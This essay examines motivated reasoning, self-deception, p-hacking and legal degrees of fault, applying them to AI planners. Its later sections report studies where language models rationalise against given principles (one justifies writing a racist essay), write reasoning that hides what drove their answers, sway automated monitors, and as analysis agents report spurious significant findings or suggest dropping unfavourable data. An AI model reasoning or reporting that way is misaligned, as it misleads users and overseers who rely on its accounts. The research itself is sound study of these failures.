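*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can justify them. A student who wants to believe she will do well may recall more successes than failures and construct a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she has searched only part of her memory, or that she could have argued the opposite. She is trying to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if she can't, she accepts the unwelcome conclusion.

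If AI planners reason as people do in Kunda's account, a planner whose training favours cheap foundations will understate the flood level only as far as it can defend. It might choose the lower of two respectable surveys, or treat the worst flood on record as a freak event. An engineer who isn't a hydrologist will struggle to fault the reasons for either choice. Motivated errors should therefore be most common where the evidence leaves room for judgement, which is often where reviewers are least able to catch them. This is an inference from an account of people, but it suggests how flaws could cluster there even if the planner knew nothing about its reviewer.

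People who mainly want to be right reason differently. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others thought more carefully and showed weaker biases. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, telling people they would have to justify their judgements helped only if they heard it before they saw the evidence. But careful thought made one error worse, because people gave more weight to irrelevant details.

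Critics in the 1970s pointed out that every result attributed to motivated reasoning might have an explanation without motives. A student who has usually done well has good grounds to expect success, whether or not she wants it. The same doubt applies to a planner that always picks the survey with the lower flood estimate. Training may have rewarded cheap plans, or the planner may have learned from documents in which engineers normally used that survey. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change what the reasoner stands to gain while keeping the evidence the same.

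### Whether self-deceivers know the truth

To lie to someone else, I have to believe one thing and try to make them believe another. If self-deception works the same way, I have to believe and disbelieve the same thing, and my plan to deceive myself should fail because I know about it.

The philosopher Donald Davidson kept much of this account. On his view, a self-deceiver recognises that the evidence favours an unwelcome conclusion, and this moves him to make himself believe the opposite. He does so intentionally, though he may only turn his attention away from the evidence. To explain how the conflicting beliefs could coexist, Davidson supposed that the mind has partitions, which keep a person from considering them together.

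Alfred Mele argued that people can deceive themselves without intending to and without ever believing the truth. On his account, a person deceives himself if his belief is false, his desires biased the way he treated the evidence, this bias produced the belief, and the evidence he had favoured the opposite. In one of Mele's examples, an author who hopes that a journal was wrong to reject his paper reads the reviewers' comments and decides that they misunderstood a complicated point. He doesn't need to think that the reviewers were right, or to set out to fool himself.

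Mele's account is simpler and covers most everyday cases, but unlike Davidson's, it doesn't capture how some people carefully avoid the one test or conversation that would settle a question, as if they knew what it would show.

If a planner fits Davidson's description, its working contains a higher flood level, or at least a judgement that the evidence supports one. The planner is then aware of the flaw in the sense used here, and a good enough search might find the evidence. The working of a planner that fits Mele's description contains only the survey it chose and its reasons for choosing it. The engineer could search that working thoroughly and find no hidden figure, but this would not show that the flood level in the plan is right.

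### Why believing your own story might pay

*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, even though people who misjudge themselves make worse decisions. A conscious liar may give himself away, but someone who believes his own story has no deceptive intent to reveal. He also avoids the mental effort of lying, and people may punish him less if the truth comes out.

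Among the commentaries published with the article, *Self-deception is adaptive in itself* (Egan, 2011) argued that self-deception benefits the individual directly, so it may have evolved for those benefits and not as a means of fooling others. *Protesting too much* (McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec) objected that the theory overlooks the moral cost of deceiving people and the question of whether listeners find self-deceivers credible. Self-deceivers' assurances can sound like a ritual, and what they say often differs from what they think. The commentary proposed instead that such talk is partly a signal to oneself.

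Fridland (2011), in *Reviewing the logic of self-deception*, argued that the term "self-deception" creates logical difficulties when applied to motivated belief and its social benefits. The theory also requires that listeners continue to be misled by sincere confidence, although evolution should have favoured listeners who discount it.

Harnad (2011) asked why "unconscious robots" would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others better. Trained planners may not need a motive. Training could favour planners that treat a convenient figure as correct, much as barnyard grass came to look like rice without any reason of its own. A model's closest equivalent to a liar's nervousness is written reasoning that mentions the higher flood level. If developers penalise plans when they see such reasoning, a planner that never considers the higher figure will do better than one that considers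 it and hides it.

### Paying people to persuade

The evolutionary theory implies that people should become more confident when they expect to persuade someone, and that this confidence should make them more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested both claims in *Deception and Self-Deception*. They gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they had scored in the top two of their group of four. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates, so exaggerating at this stage would have cost them money.

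People who expected to persuade someone estimated, on average, that they had a 62.0% chance of being in the top two of their group of four, compared with 57.8% for the others. An accurate average would have been 50%, so both groups were overconfident. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was not statistically significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic person. But a follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

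To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers had to change a person's confidence and nothing else. Before the meetings, a computer drew a coloured ball for each contestant. A black ball was good news because it was three times as likely for someone in the top two as for someone outside it, but some people received good or bad news they hadn't earned. Each contestant then spoke a single sentence to each employer, stating a probability of being in the top two. Employers were paid more if they judged the contestants accurately.

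Each extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence raised an employer's rating by about 0.32 points. Part of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the probability the contestant had stated, so manner seems to have mattered as well as words. Once they controlled for confidence, being in the top two made no detectable difference to the rating.

Both claims therefore have support, but the combined effect is small. If the prospect of persuading adds four to six points of confidence, and each of those points raises a contestant's rating by 0.32 points, self-deception would raise the rating by only one or two points. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, also found both effects in a later experiment. When participants could gather information about their own performance, they searched in ways that made good news more likely.

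### Advisers who learn their commission first

*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) used timing to separate self-deception from ordinary dishonesty. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their choice. Some learned about the commission before they evaluated the investments, and others afterwards. A simple liar would give the same advice either way, but advisers who learned about the commission first were more biased. Knowing what they stood to gain seems to have affected how they judged the investments.

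*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2023), by two of the same researchers, examined this more closely in experiments with 9,323 advisers. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B's chance of paying $2 was either 80% or 40%, with each equally likely. The adviser saw the result of one random draw from B and earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product.

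The draw shows which product is better. If it pays $2, the chance that B is the good version rises from a half to two-thirds, and B is worth $1.33 on average, compared with $1.20 for A. If it pays nothing, the chance falls to a quarter and B is worth $1.00. All advisers knew both the draw and the commission before recommending a product, so the order in which they learned them should have made no difference. But when the commission favored the worse product, advisers who saw the draw first were more likely to recommend the better one than those who saw the commission first.

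Advisers then chose whether to see the draw or the commission first, and got their choice 75% of the time. Some paid for their choice: 30% paid to see the draw first, and 41% paid to see the commission first. When the draw and commission conflicted, advisers who chose to see the commission first and got their choice recommended the product that earned them a commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who chose the draw first and got it. The gap disappeared among advisers who didn't get their choice, so selfish people's preference for seeing the commission first can't be the only explanation.

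This bears on the old puzzle of whether a plan to deceive oneself must be self-defeating. Advisers who chose the more tempting order, learning their commission first, still gave more self-serving advice when they got it. But they may not have been planning to deceive themselves, since people might want to know their pay first for many reasons. Advisers' beliefs are better evidence of self-deception. When the draw went against their commission, their estimates of B's quality stayed closer to the starting odds, as if they had partly ignored the draw.

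An engineer could use this method by asking a planner for the flood level before giving it the budget. This might help if the budget biases the estimate, but it would do little if training has taught the planner to prefer cheap foundations, because that incentive came before the task.

### Reasoning that follows training

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied what happens when training and later instructions conflict. They trained several copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, each to favour one kind of answer. One copy learned to recommend immediate rewards over larger delayed ones, and another learned the reverse. Others learned to prefer safe options, to prefer risky ones, or to comply with harmful requests. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the training put no direct pressure on its content.

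The researchers then gave each model a list of principles that called for the opposite of what it had learned. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to fit their answers. One model that was supposed to seek the greatest long-term benefit recommended taking a reward now, partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and lead them to fight racism.

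Models found reasons for caution or risk, depending on which they had been trained towards. This resembles Kunda's observation that people may be able to justify opposite conclusions on different occasions. The models are therefore unlikely to have simply found the better argument, although training may have changed what they treated as a good reason, much as the critics of the 1970s would suggest.

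Another AI model rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples and came within one point of the model's rating on 46. In the main experiments, the researchers asked the tested model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. With stricter instructions that left out this step, the tested models obeyed more often, but in most settings their obedience still declined with training.

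Howe and Carroll used one small model, ran each experiment once, and trained only on examples that conflicted with the later principles, which a real developer would be unlikely to do on purpose. Their results show that training can produce motivated reasoning, but not how often it does in commercial systems. Greenblatt suspected that motivated reasoning was one cause of apparent-success-seeking, but he had no such controlled comparison. Howe and Carroll also found that reading a model's reasoning can lead a small automated monitor to approve an answer it would otherwise have rejected.

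### Looking beneath the written reasons

A model's written reasoning can also omit what determined its answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint (*Catching rationalization in the act*, 2026). The hint might be an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a label marking one option as correct. They called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and studied cases in which its written reasoning never mentioned the hint.

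They then trained *probes*, which are simple programs that make predictions from a model's internal activity. The probes could partly predict whether the model would switch before it had written any reasoning. Given a random case of switching and a random case without it, they ranked the switching case higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These early probes were about as good as a small OpenAI model that read all the reasoning at distinguishing models that had switched from models that would have chosen the hinted option anyway. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the OpenAI model.

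In one example, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint seems to have become important again as the model approached its answer, even though the model never mentioned it.

"Motivated" has a weaker meaning here than in Kunda's work, because an expert's opinion is evidence and a model that follows it may be reasoning sensibly. The model's fault is not disclosing that it did so. The researchers also trained the probes on cases where they knew the hint and had the model's answer without it, so the probes may not work on subtler influences. Even a perfect probe of this kind would detect the influence on an answer, not a suppressed correct answer. If the clinic's planner fits Mele's description, a probe might show that the budget shaped its flood estimate, but it couldn't recover a better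 estimate that the planner never made.

### What a sincere planner can tell a reviewer

A sincere speaker isn't lying, but may have reached the belief in an unreliable way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner gets the flood level right in 80 of 100 plans. If it is sincerely confident about 90% of its right estimates and 30% of its wrong ones, it will be confident in 78 plans and right in 72 of them, or 92%. If motivated reasoning makes it confident about 90% of its wrong estimates too, it will be confident in 90 plans and right in 72 of them, or 80%, which is the same as its accuracy across all plans. The planner is still sincere, but the engineer can no longer use its confidence to judge which estimates are more likely to be right. Researchers who believe the results of their own flexible analyses can mislead readers in the same way.

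Sincerity is harder to define for a model. A person is sincere if she says what she believes, and Schwardmann and van der Weele could test what people believed by asking them privately and paying them for accurate answers. An engineer could try something similar by asking the planner for the flood level in a new session, with no plan at stake. If the new figure is higher, the plan may not reflect the planner's best estimate, though the different wording of the question could also explain the gap. If the planner gives the same low figure, it is probably sincere in this sense, but a bias from training may have lowered both figures.

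A stricter meaning would require the planner's stated reasons to be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful*. Howe and Carroll point out that reasoning can be faithful and still motivated, or unfaithful without being motivated. The table applies their distinction to the clinic.

| | The written reasons produced the answer | Something else produced the answer |
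|---|---|---|
| Reasoning not bent | The planner weighs both surveys fairly and describes how it did so. | The planner weighs both surveys fairly but writes out a standard textbook calculation instead. |
| Reasoning bent | The planner finds the lower survey more convincing because of its training, and gives the reasons that convinced it. | The budget determines the flood level, and the planner then writes a case for the lower survey. |

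A planner in any of the four cells might have no higher private estimate, so it could be sincere about its conclusion even if its account of its reasons is wrong. Without deciding which cell the planner belongs in, the engineer can get some useful evidence by running it several times on the same site data with a generous budget and several times with a tight one. The budget doesn't change the river, so if the estimated flood level is consistently lower with the tight budget, the budget is influencing the estimate, even if none of the written reasons mention money.

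## Questionable research practices

*Questionable research practices* fall between honest error and fraud. Scientists may collect real data, run standard tests and report the results accurately, but still mislead readers by letting those results influence choices they should have made beforehand. For example, they may stop collecting data as soon as the result looks good, measure several outcomes and report only the ones that worked, or find a pattern in the data and present it as the hypothesis the study set out to test.

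The survey *Researchers on research integrity* told respondents that questionable research practices "might happen unintentionally" and were not misconduct. A journal's reviewer, much like the engineer with the clinic plan, sees the finished work but not the versions the writer discarded.

### How small freedoms add up

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers in many fields call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, so a single test planned in advance should give a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real effect. With *n* independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three tests and 64% for twenty.

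In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated how often a few ordinary freedoms in research lead to false positives. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 sets of random data with no real effect, normally with two groups of 20 people, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
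| Choose between two related outcomes or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Decide whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and choose which to report | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The first figure is below the 14% expected from three independent tests because the outcomes overlap. Checking the data more often raises the false positive rate above the figure in the second row. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests again after adding each further person per group, and gives up at 50 will find a significant effect 22% of the time.

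Simmons and colleagues also used such freedoms on real data to "show" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). They chose a conclusion that had to be false, but most false conclusions are less obvious, and the individual choices behind them are easy to defend. In about 30 psychology articles, they found many different rules for excluding responses as too slow, including cut-offs from 1 to 5 seconds. They attributed researchers' use of these freedoms to such ambiguity and the wish for a significant result, not to malice.

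The 61% is the rate for a researcher who uses all four freedoms and accepts any significant result. It is not an estimate of how many published findings are false, although Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) reports that many articles have cited it as one.

### One analysis can be enough

Researchers accused of p-hacking often reply that they ran only one analysis. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains why that may not help. A test planned in advance can be written T(y; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for the choices made in analysing it. If the researcher looks at the data before making those choices, the test becomes T(y; φ(y)). She still runs only one test, but different data would have led her to a different one, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

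Suppose a researcher expects a new teaching method to help either boys or girls. She sees that the difference is larger among girls and tests only them, at the 5% level. If the method has no effect, and the two groups are independent and equally large and variable, her test will be significant whenever a test of either group would have been. Her false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

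Gelman and Loken's best-known example is a set of experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who claimed to have found extrasensory perception in students. In the first experiment, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures better than chance, but did no better than chance with other pictures. Bem and two colleagues replied to critics that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research and that he hadn't searched the data for it. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt this, but they objected that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. Bem's theory would have fitted many other results equally well, including worse guesses for erotic pictures or a difference between men and women.

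Gelman and Loken accept that it is slightly paradoxical to criticise a study for analyses its author would have run on data he never saw, but a p-value also depends on data that nobody saw. The practical difficulty for a reviewer is that a researcher who followed a forking path can honestly deny having searched, and the record of her work will show no search.

### How common the practices are

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published the best-known survey of these practices in 2012, covering psychologists at American universities. They promised some respondents a donation to charity that depended on a truthfulness score. Respondents also guessed what others would answer, and the score rewarded answers that turned out to be more common than people had predicted. Respondents with this incentive admitted more. Simmons and colleagues, who cited the survey before it was published,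 reported that about 70% admitted deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results, though the published rate was lower.

*Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) repeated the survey in Italy. Admission rates for ten practices were similar to the American ones, and 88% of respondents admitted at least one. The problem extends beyond psychology and these two countries. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed academic researchers across the Netherlands, and *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites a 2020 national survey as evidence that Dutch researchers engage in these practices too.

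Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz objected in 2016 that surveys like John's overstate how often researchers use these practices, because they count someone who used a practice once the same as someone who uses it in every paper. For example, if every researcher surveyed had written 20 papers and 60% of them had used a practice in just one, the admission rate would be 60%, but the practice would affect only 3% of the papers.

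A later survey of 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries supports the distinction. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) complain that people often confuse the use of these practices with their prevalence, and their subtitle describes "widespread involvement but not systematic use". The meta-analyses cited in the article on PhD candidates give far lower rates than the Italian survey, with 10% to 13% of researchers admitting questionable practices and 2% to 3% admitting fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A prevalence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which practices the survey listed and what period it covered.

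### Accepting a study before its results exist

Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure rules that would require authors, for example, to list every outcome they measured and to report their results both with and without any data they excluded. They acknowledged that these rules wouldn't stop deliberate deception, since the rules rely on authors to disclose honestly.

In *preregistration*, researchers record their hypothesis, measures and planned analysis before they collect any data. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which analyses they planned. Journals may still prefer positive results, however. A *registered report* deals with both problems. The journal reviews the question and methods first, and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. An honest researcher, a self-deceiver and an opportunist all have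 much less to gain from a significant result, so the journal doesn't have to work out which of them submitted the study. Someone could still cheat by inventing data or secretly seeing the results before registering.

In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports with standard ones in psychology. They found support for the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard ones. Questionable practices are only one possible cause of this gap.

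Journals' choices about what to publish could fully explain the high share of positive results in the literature. Suppose 52% of hypotheses are true, studies detect 80% of real effects, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive. Then 44% of all studies will have positive results (0.52 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.05). If journals publish every positive study and only one in thirty of the others, 96% of published studies will be positive, even if every researcher ran the analysis she had planned. The same thing happens if researchers don't submit their negative results.

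Researchers might also choose registered reports for riskier ideas, or for replications of findings they doubt. This could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If studies detect 80% of real effects, then without selection no more than 80% of studies can have positive results, even if every hypothesis is true. Standard studies could reach 96% without selection only if almost all their hypotheses were true and they detected almost every real effect. If registered reports have larger samples, as reviewers may well demand, they should detect more real effects, which would narrow the gap.

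The comparison is therefore strong evidence of selection somewhere between the idea and the published paper, but it can't show how much of that selection is due to journals and how much to researchers. An editor deciding whether to adopt the format doesn't need to know, because the format addresses both.

### AI agents that analyse data

AI agents now do much of this work, and they can try dozens of analyses in minutes. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents data from an imaginary trial of an employment programme. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and the programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers asked the agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study.

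OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on 97 of 99 datasets. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would give a significant result only 60% of the time, so Luna must also have varied something else, such as the group of participants or the form of the analysis.

The prompt encouraged the agents to explore, and a person given the same request might have done the same, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether the agents were disobedient. The experiment is more informative about review. When the researchers ran Luna's finished programs on new data that contained no real effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should. A statistician checking the code would find a sound test, because the flaw is in how the agent chose the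 test, and the code doesn't show that choice.

An agent's own account may not show it either. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna survey data from 46 countries and a request from a fictional pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. After the first of six regressions, Luna logged that running the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But it then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". The finding went against the think tank's politics, so Luna seems to have favored a clear result over the answer its client wanted.

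To measure how much the result had influenced this choice, the researchers reset the agent and ran it 1,000 times on random subsets of the countries, which they couldn't do with a person. Luna chose the same analysis in 79 of the 500 runs where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original, and in 32 of the 500 where it didn't. From these counts, they calculated that a p-value that low made Luna 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis as it was overall. Multiplying the original p-value of 0.0123 by this factor gives a corrected value of about 0.030, so the finding remained significant.

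This correction doesn't depend on what the agent intended, or on whether its "breadth check" was sincere. In the employment trials, it cut Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. But it assumes that agents accurately describe the analyses they chose, and that their way of choosing carries over from small samples to the full data.

Asking an agent to correct for its own search is less reliable. On data about minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, while the correction based on reruns gave 0.053. The agent had counted only the analyses it ran, not those it would have run on different data, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe. On subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194.

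An agent's stated beliefs can also affect what it finds. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opposing views on four questions, told them all to analyse the data rigorously, and had each one fit 100 models and report one. On immigration and welfare, the gap between the two sides' results was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The agents' results were nearly identical at first and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. When a simple model showed a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and added controls.

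Reviewers found nothing seriously wrong with most of the reports. An AI reviewer passed 86% of them across the four questions, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40.

That particular bias may already be fading. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment and got similar results from Sonnet 4.6, but the effect disappeared in Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Luna still found a significant effect in 97 of 99 datasets that contained none. On the minimum-wage data, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with its most striking result, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence", and its choices did not detectably depend on significance. But on the employment data, it reported a false positive three times out of four.

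Direct pressure from a user doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), an instruction to choose the defensible result closest to the hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates, but it reversed one agent's conclusion about what they meant. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes real product tests in which experimenters wanted good news and, in a number of sessions, an agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days.

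A test planned in advance is much more likely to detect a real effect than a search whose results are corrected afterwards. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the employment programme a real effect of 6.2 percentage points, a test specified beforehand detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected results of the agents' searches were significant only 49% of the time.

But agents also make it easier to cheat on a preregistration, since a researcher can try out several analyses of existing data in minutes and then register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises a similar problem for studies that use a language model to label or generate data, because researchers can privately test an analysis on any released model before registering it. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody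 can know the result in advance.

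## Legal degrees of fault between accident and intent

Criminal courts need more grades of fault than "accident" and "on purpose", because the same death can lead to probation or to decades in prison depending on what the defendant was thinking. The American grades of fault come mostly from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) counts 34 states that have adopted the code or been heavily influenced by it.

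### Four mental states, and none

Suppose a designer plans an earth dam. Water seeping through such a dam can wash out soil until the dam collapses. Engineers have long known about this failure mode, called internal erosion, but the plan doesn't mention it. The dam fails and people die. Section 2.02 of the Code defines four mental states, and some offences require none of them. The cases in the table are invented.

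| Grade | What it requires | Why the plan omits internal erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The designer wants the dam to collapse and kill people. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wants the contract, but her soil tests leave her practically certain that the dam will collapse and kill people. |
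| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | She is aware of a substantial risk of a deadly collapse, and leaves it out to avoid a costly redesign. |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross departure from reasonable care | Internal erosion never occurs to her, though it would occur to any competent dam designer. |
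| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's mind | She covers it thoroughly, but a software fault drops the page from the filed copy. |

The last designer is guilty only if a statute punishes anyone who files an incomplete dam plan, whatever the reason. The Code allows this liability without fault for minor offences called violations, and for offences defined in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

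A higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so the first designer can be convicted of reckless killing even if she killed on purpose. If an offence's definition doesn't specify a grade, the Code requires at least recklessness. That default roughly matches the line between planners that are aware of a problem and planners that aren't. Only the first three designers know that something is wrong.

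The match is only rough because the grades apply separately to each element of an offence. The reckless designer leaves out the page on purpose, knows the plan is incomplete, and is reckless only about the deaths. A planner might likewise represent an omission as a flaw without representing the collapse that could follow. Anyone who claims that a planner "knew" therefore has to specify whether it knew only about the flaw or also about the possible collapse.

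The Code doesn't directly cover an AI planner, because it defines an act as a bodily movement and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association. Its degrees of fault apply to a planner only by analogy, though they apply in full to the people who build and use one.

### Suspecting and not looking

The designer might also suspect that the soil is dangerous and cancel the tests to avoid finding out, which courts call *wilful blindness*. She doesn't quite know about the danger, but it would be odd if she could escape a charge that requires knowledge by arranging her own ignorance.

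The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one of SEB's fryers and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then got a lawyer's opinion that it was free to sell the copy, but didn't tell the lawyer that it had copied anything, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement*. Under the test, as summarized on FindLaw, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The Court found the evidence against Pentalpha sufficient. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had no convincing reason to substitute one for the other.

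Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, even without deliberate avoidance, unless he actually believes that it doesn't exist. That exception protects the sincere self-deceiver in Mele's account, who never believes the unwelcome truth. Davidson's self-deceiver, who turns away from evidence because he sees what it suggests, fits wilful blindness much better.

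An older English case, *Derry v Peek* (1889), deals with reckless false statements. The directors of a tramway company had announced in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. But it needed official consent, which it mostly failed to get, and an investor who had relied on the prospectus sued. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. The directors won because they had honestly believed what they wrote, and carelessness in reaching an honest belief was not fraud.

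In *Derry v Peek*, "reckless" means speaking without a genuine belief in what one says, which differs from the Code's sense of consciously running a risk of harm. If a designer writes "no significant failure modes remain" because plans usually end that way, and has no view on whether it is true, the statement could be fraudulent even though she never thought about a collapse. This is close to the indifference to truth that Liang and colleagues tried to measure in language models. A planner that sincerely believes its own biased estimate would be more like the directors in *Derry*.

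### Whether people can tell the grades apart

Jurors have to infer a defendant's mental state from evidence about an act they didn't see. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people can distinguish the Code's grades when the evidence is unusually clear. The researchers wrote 30 short stories about a man named John who causes some harm, such as a bicycle crash or an avalanche. Each story had five versions that differed only in the middle sentence, which indicated John's mental state. Nine professors of criminal law classified 84% of the versions as the researchers had intended.

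In one experiment, 201 people each read one version of every story, with the definitions in front of them, and chose the mental state that fitted best. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

| John's mental state | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Purposeful | 78% |
| Knowing | 50% |
| Reckless | 40% |
| Negligent | 48% |
| Blameless | 88% |

Other participants rated how much John deserved punishment. They punished purposeful harm most, negligent harm much less and blameless harm least, as the Code assumes. But their ratings for knowing and reckless harm differed significantly in only 6 of the 30 stories, and in one of those they punished recklessness more. Neither reading the definitions nor practicing sorting helped. In Colorado at the time, a knowing killing carried a mandatory 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless one carried two to six years, and the judge could choose probation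 instead.

The wording may have caused some of the confusion. Many of the reckless versions described John as choosing to ignore a risk, which sounds worse than being "practically certain" of harm. Ginther and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, tested different wording in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. Participants were better at recognising recklessness with the new wording, though recklessness and knowledge were still the hardest grades to classify. They still didn't punish the two differently, which suggests that many people see little moral difference between running a large risk and accepting a near certainty.

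The difference between knowledge and recklessness may still exist in the mind of the person who acts. *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* reports that a machine-learning program could use brain scans to classify participants as knowing or reckless with high accuracy. Probes of an AI model's internal activity might in principle detect a similar difference. But the experiment controlled what participants knew about the risks, and a reviewer can rarely control what a planner knows.

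People can also be too quick to see intent. Ginther and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which an employer sent a worker to do an electrical repair, and the worker was electrocuted. Even when the employer had thought there was only a 3% chance of injury, 35% of participants in the reckless condition judged that he had acted intentionally. A reviewer who learns about a planner's flaw from a disaster may well make the same mistake. The stories in these experiments also stated John's mental state almost outright, while no dam plan would include that information about its planner.

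### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Courts could assess fault without establishing what an AI planner had in mind. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so laws that depend on intent could leave the use of AI unpunished. They propose two approaches that courts already use for people and corporations. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold the people and companies who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

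In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin think the best justification for this subjective standard, which depends on the speaker's state of mind, is that a stricter rule would frighten people out of saying valuable things. An AI program has no liberty to protect and is not frightened into silence, so they see no reason to give its users the benefit of the subjective standard. They add that nobody should be able to lower the care they owe by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

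For the dam, a court following this approach would need evidence about the people who developed and used the planner. It would ask whether the developer could have foreseen that the planner would omit standard failure modes, whether anyone tested it on earth dams, whether a safer design would have been affordable, and whether the firm that used it had a dam engineer check the list of failure modes. Documents and expert witnesses could answer all of these questions without anyone examining the model.

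Ayres and Balkin mention the case of Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice by the company. The court assessed the company's fault, as Ayres and Balkin think courts should, but they would not have required proof of malice for a chatbot's output.

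The presumption about foreseeable consequences is less useful outside court. It would treat a planner that relies on an outdated soil map the same as one that hides the danger, as long as the flaw was foreseeable in both cases. That may be fair to the people downstream, who need compensation either way. But intent also matters for a reason unrelated to liberty. It helps predict what an agent will do next, since someone who wants a dam to collapse will look for another way if the first one fails.

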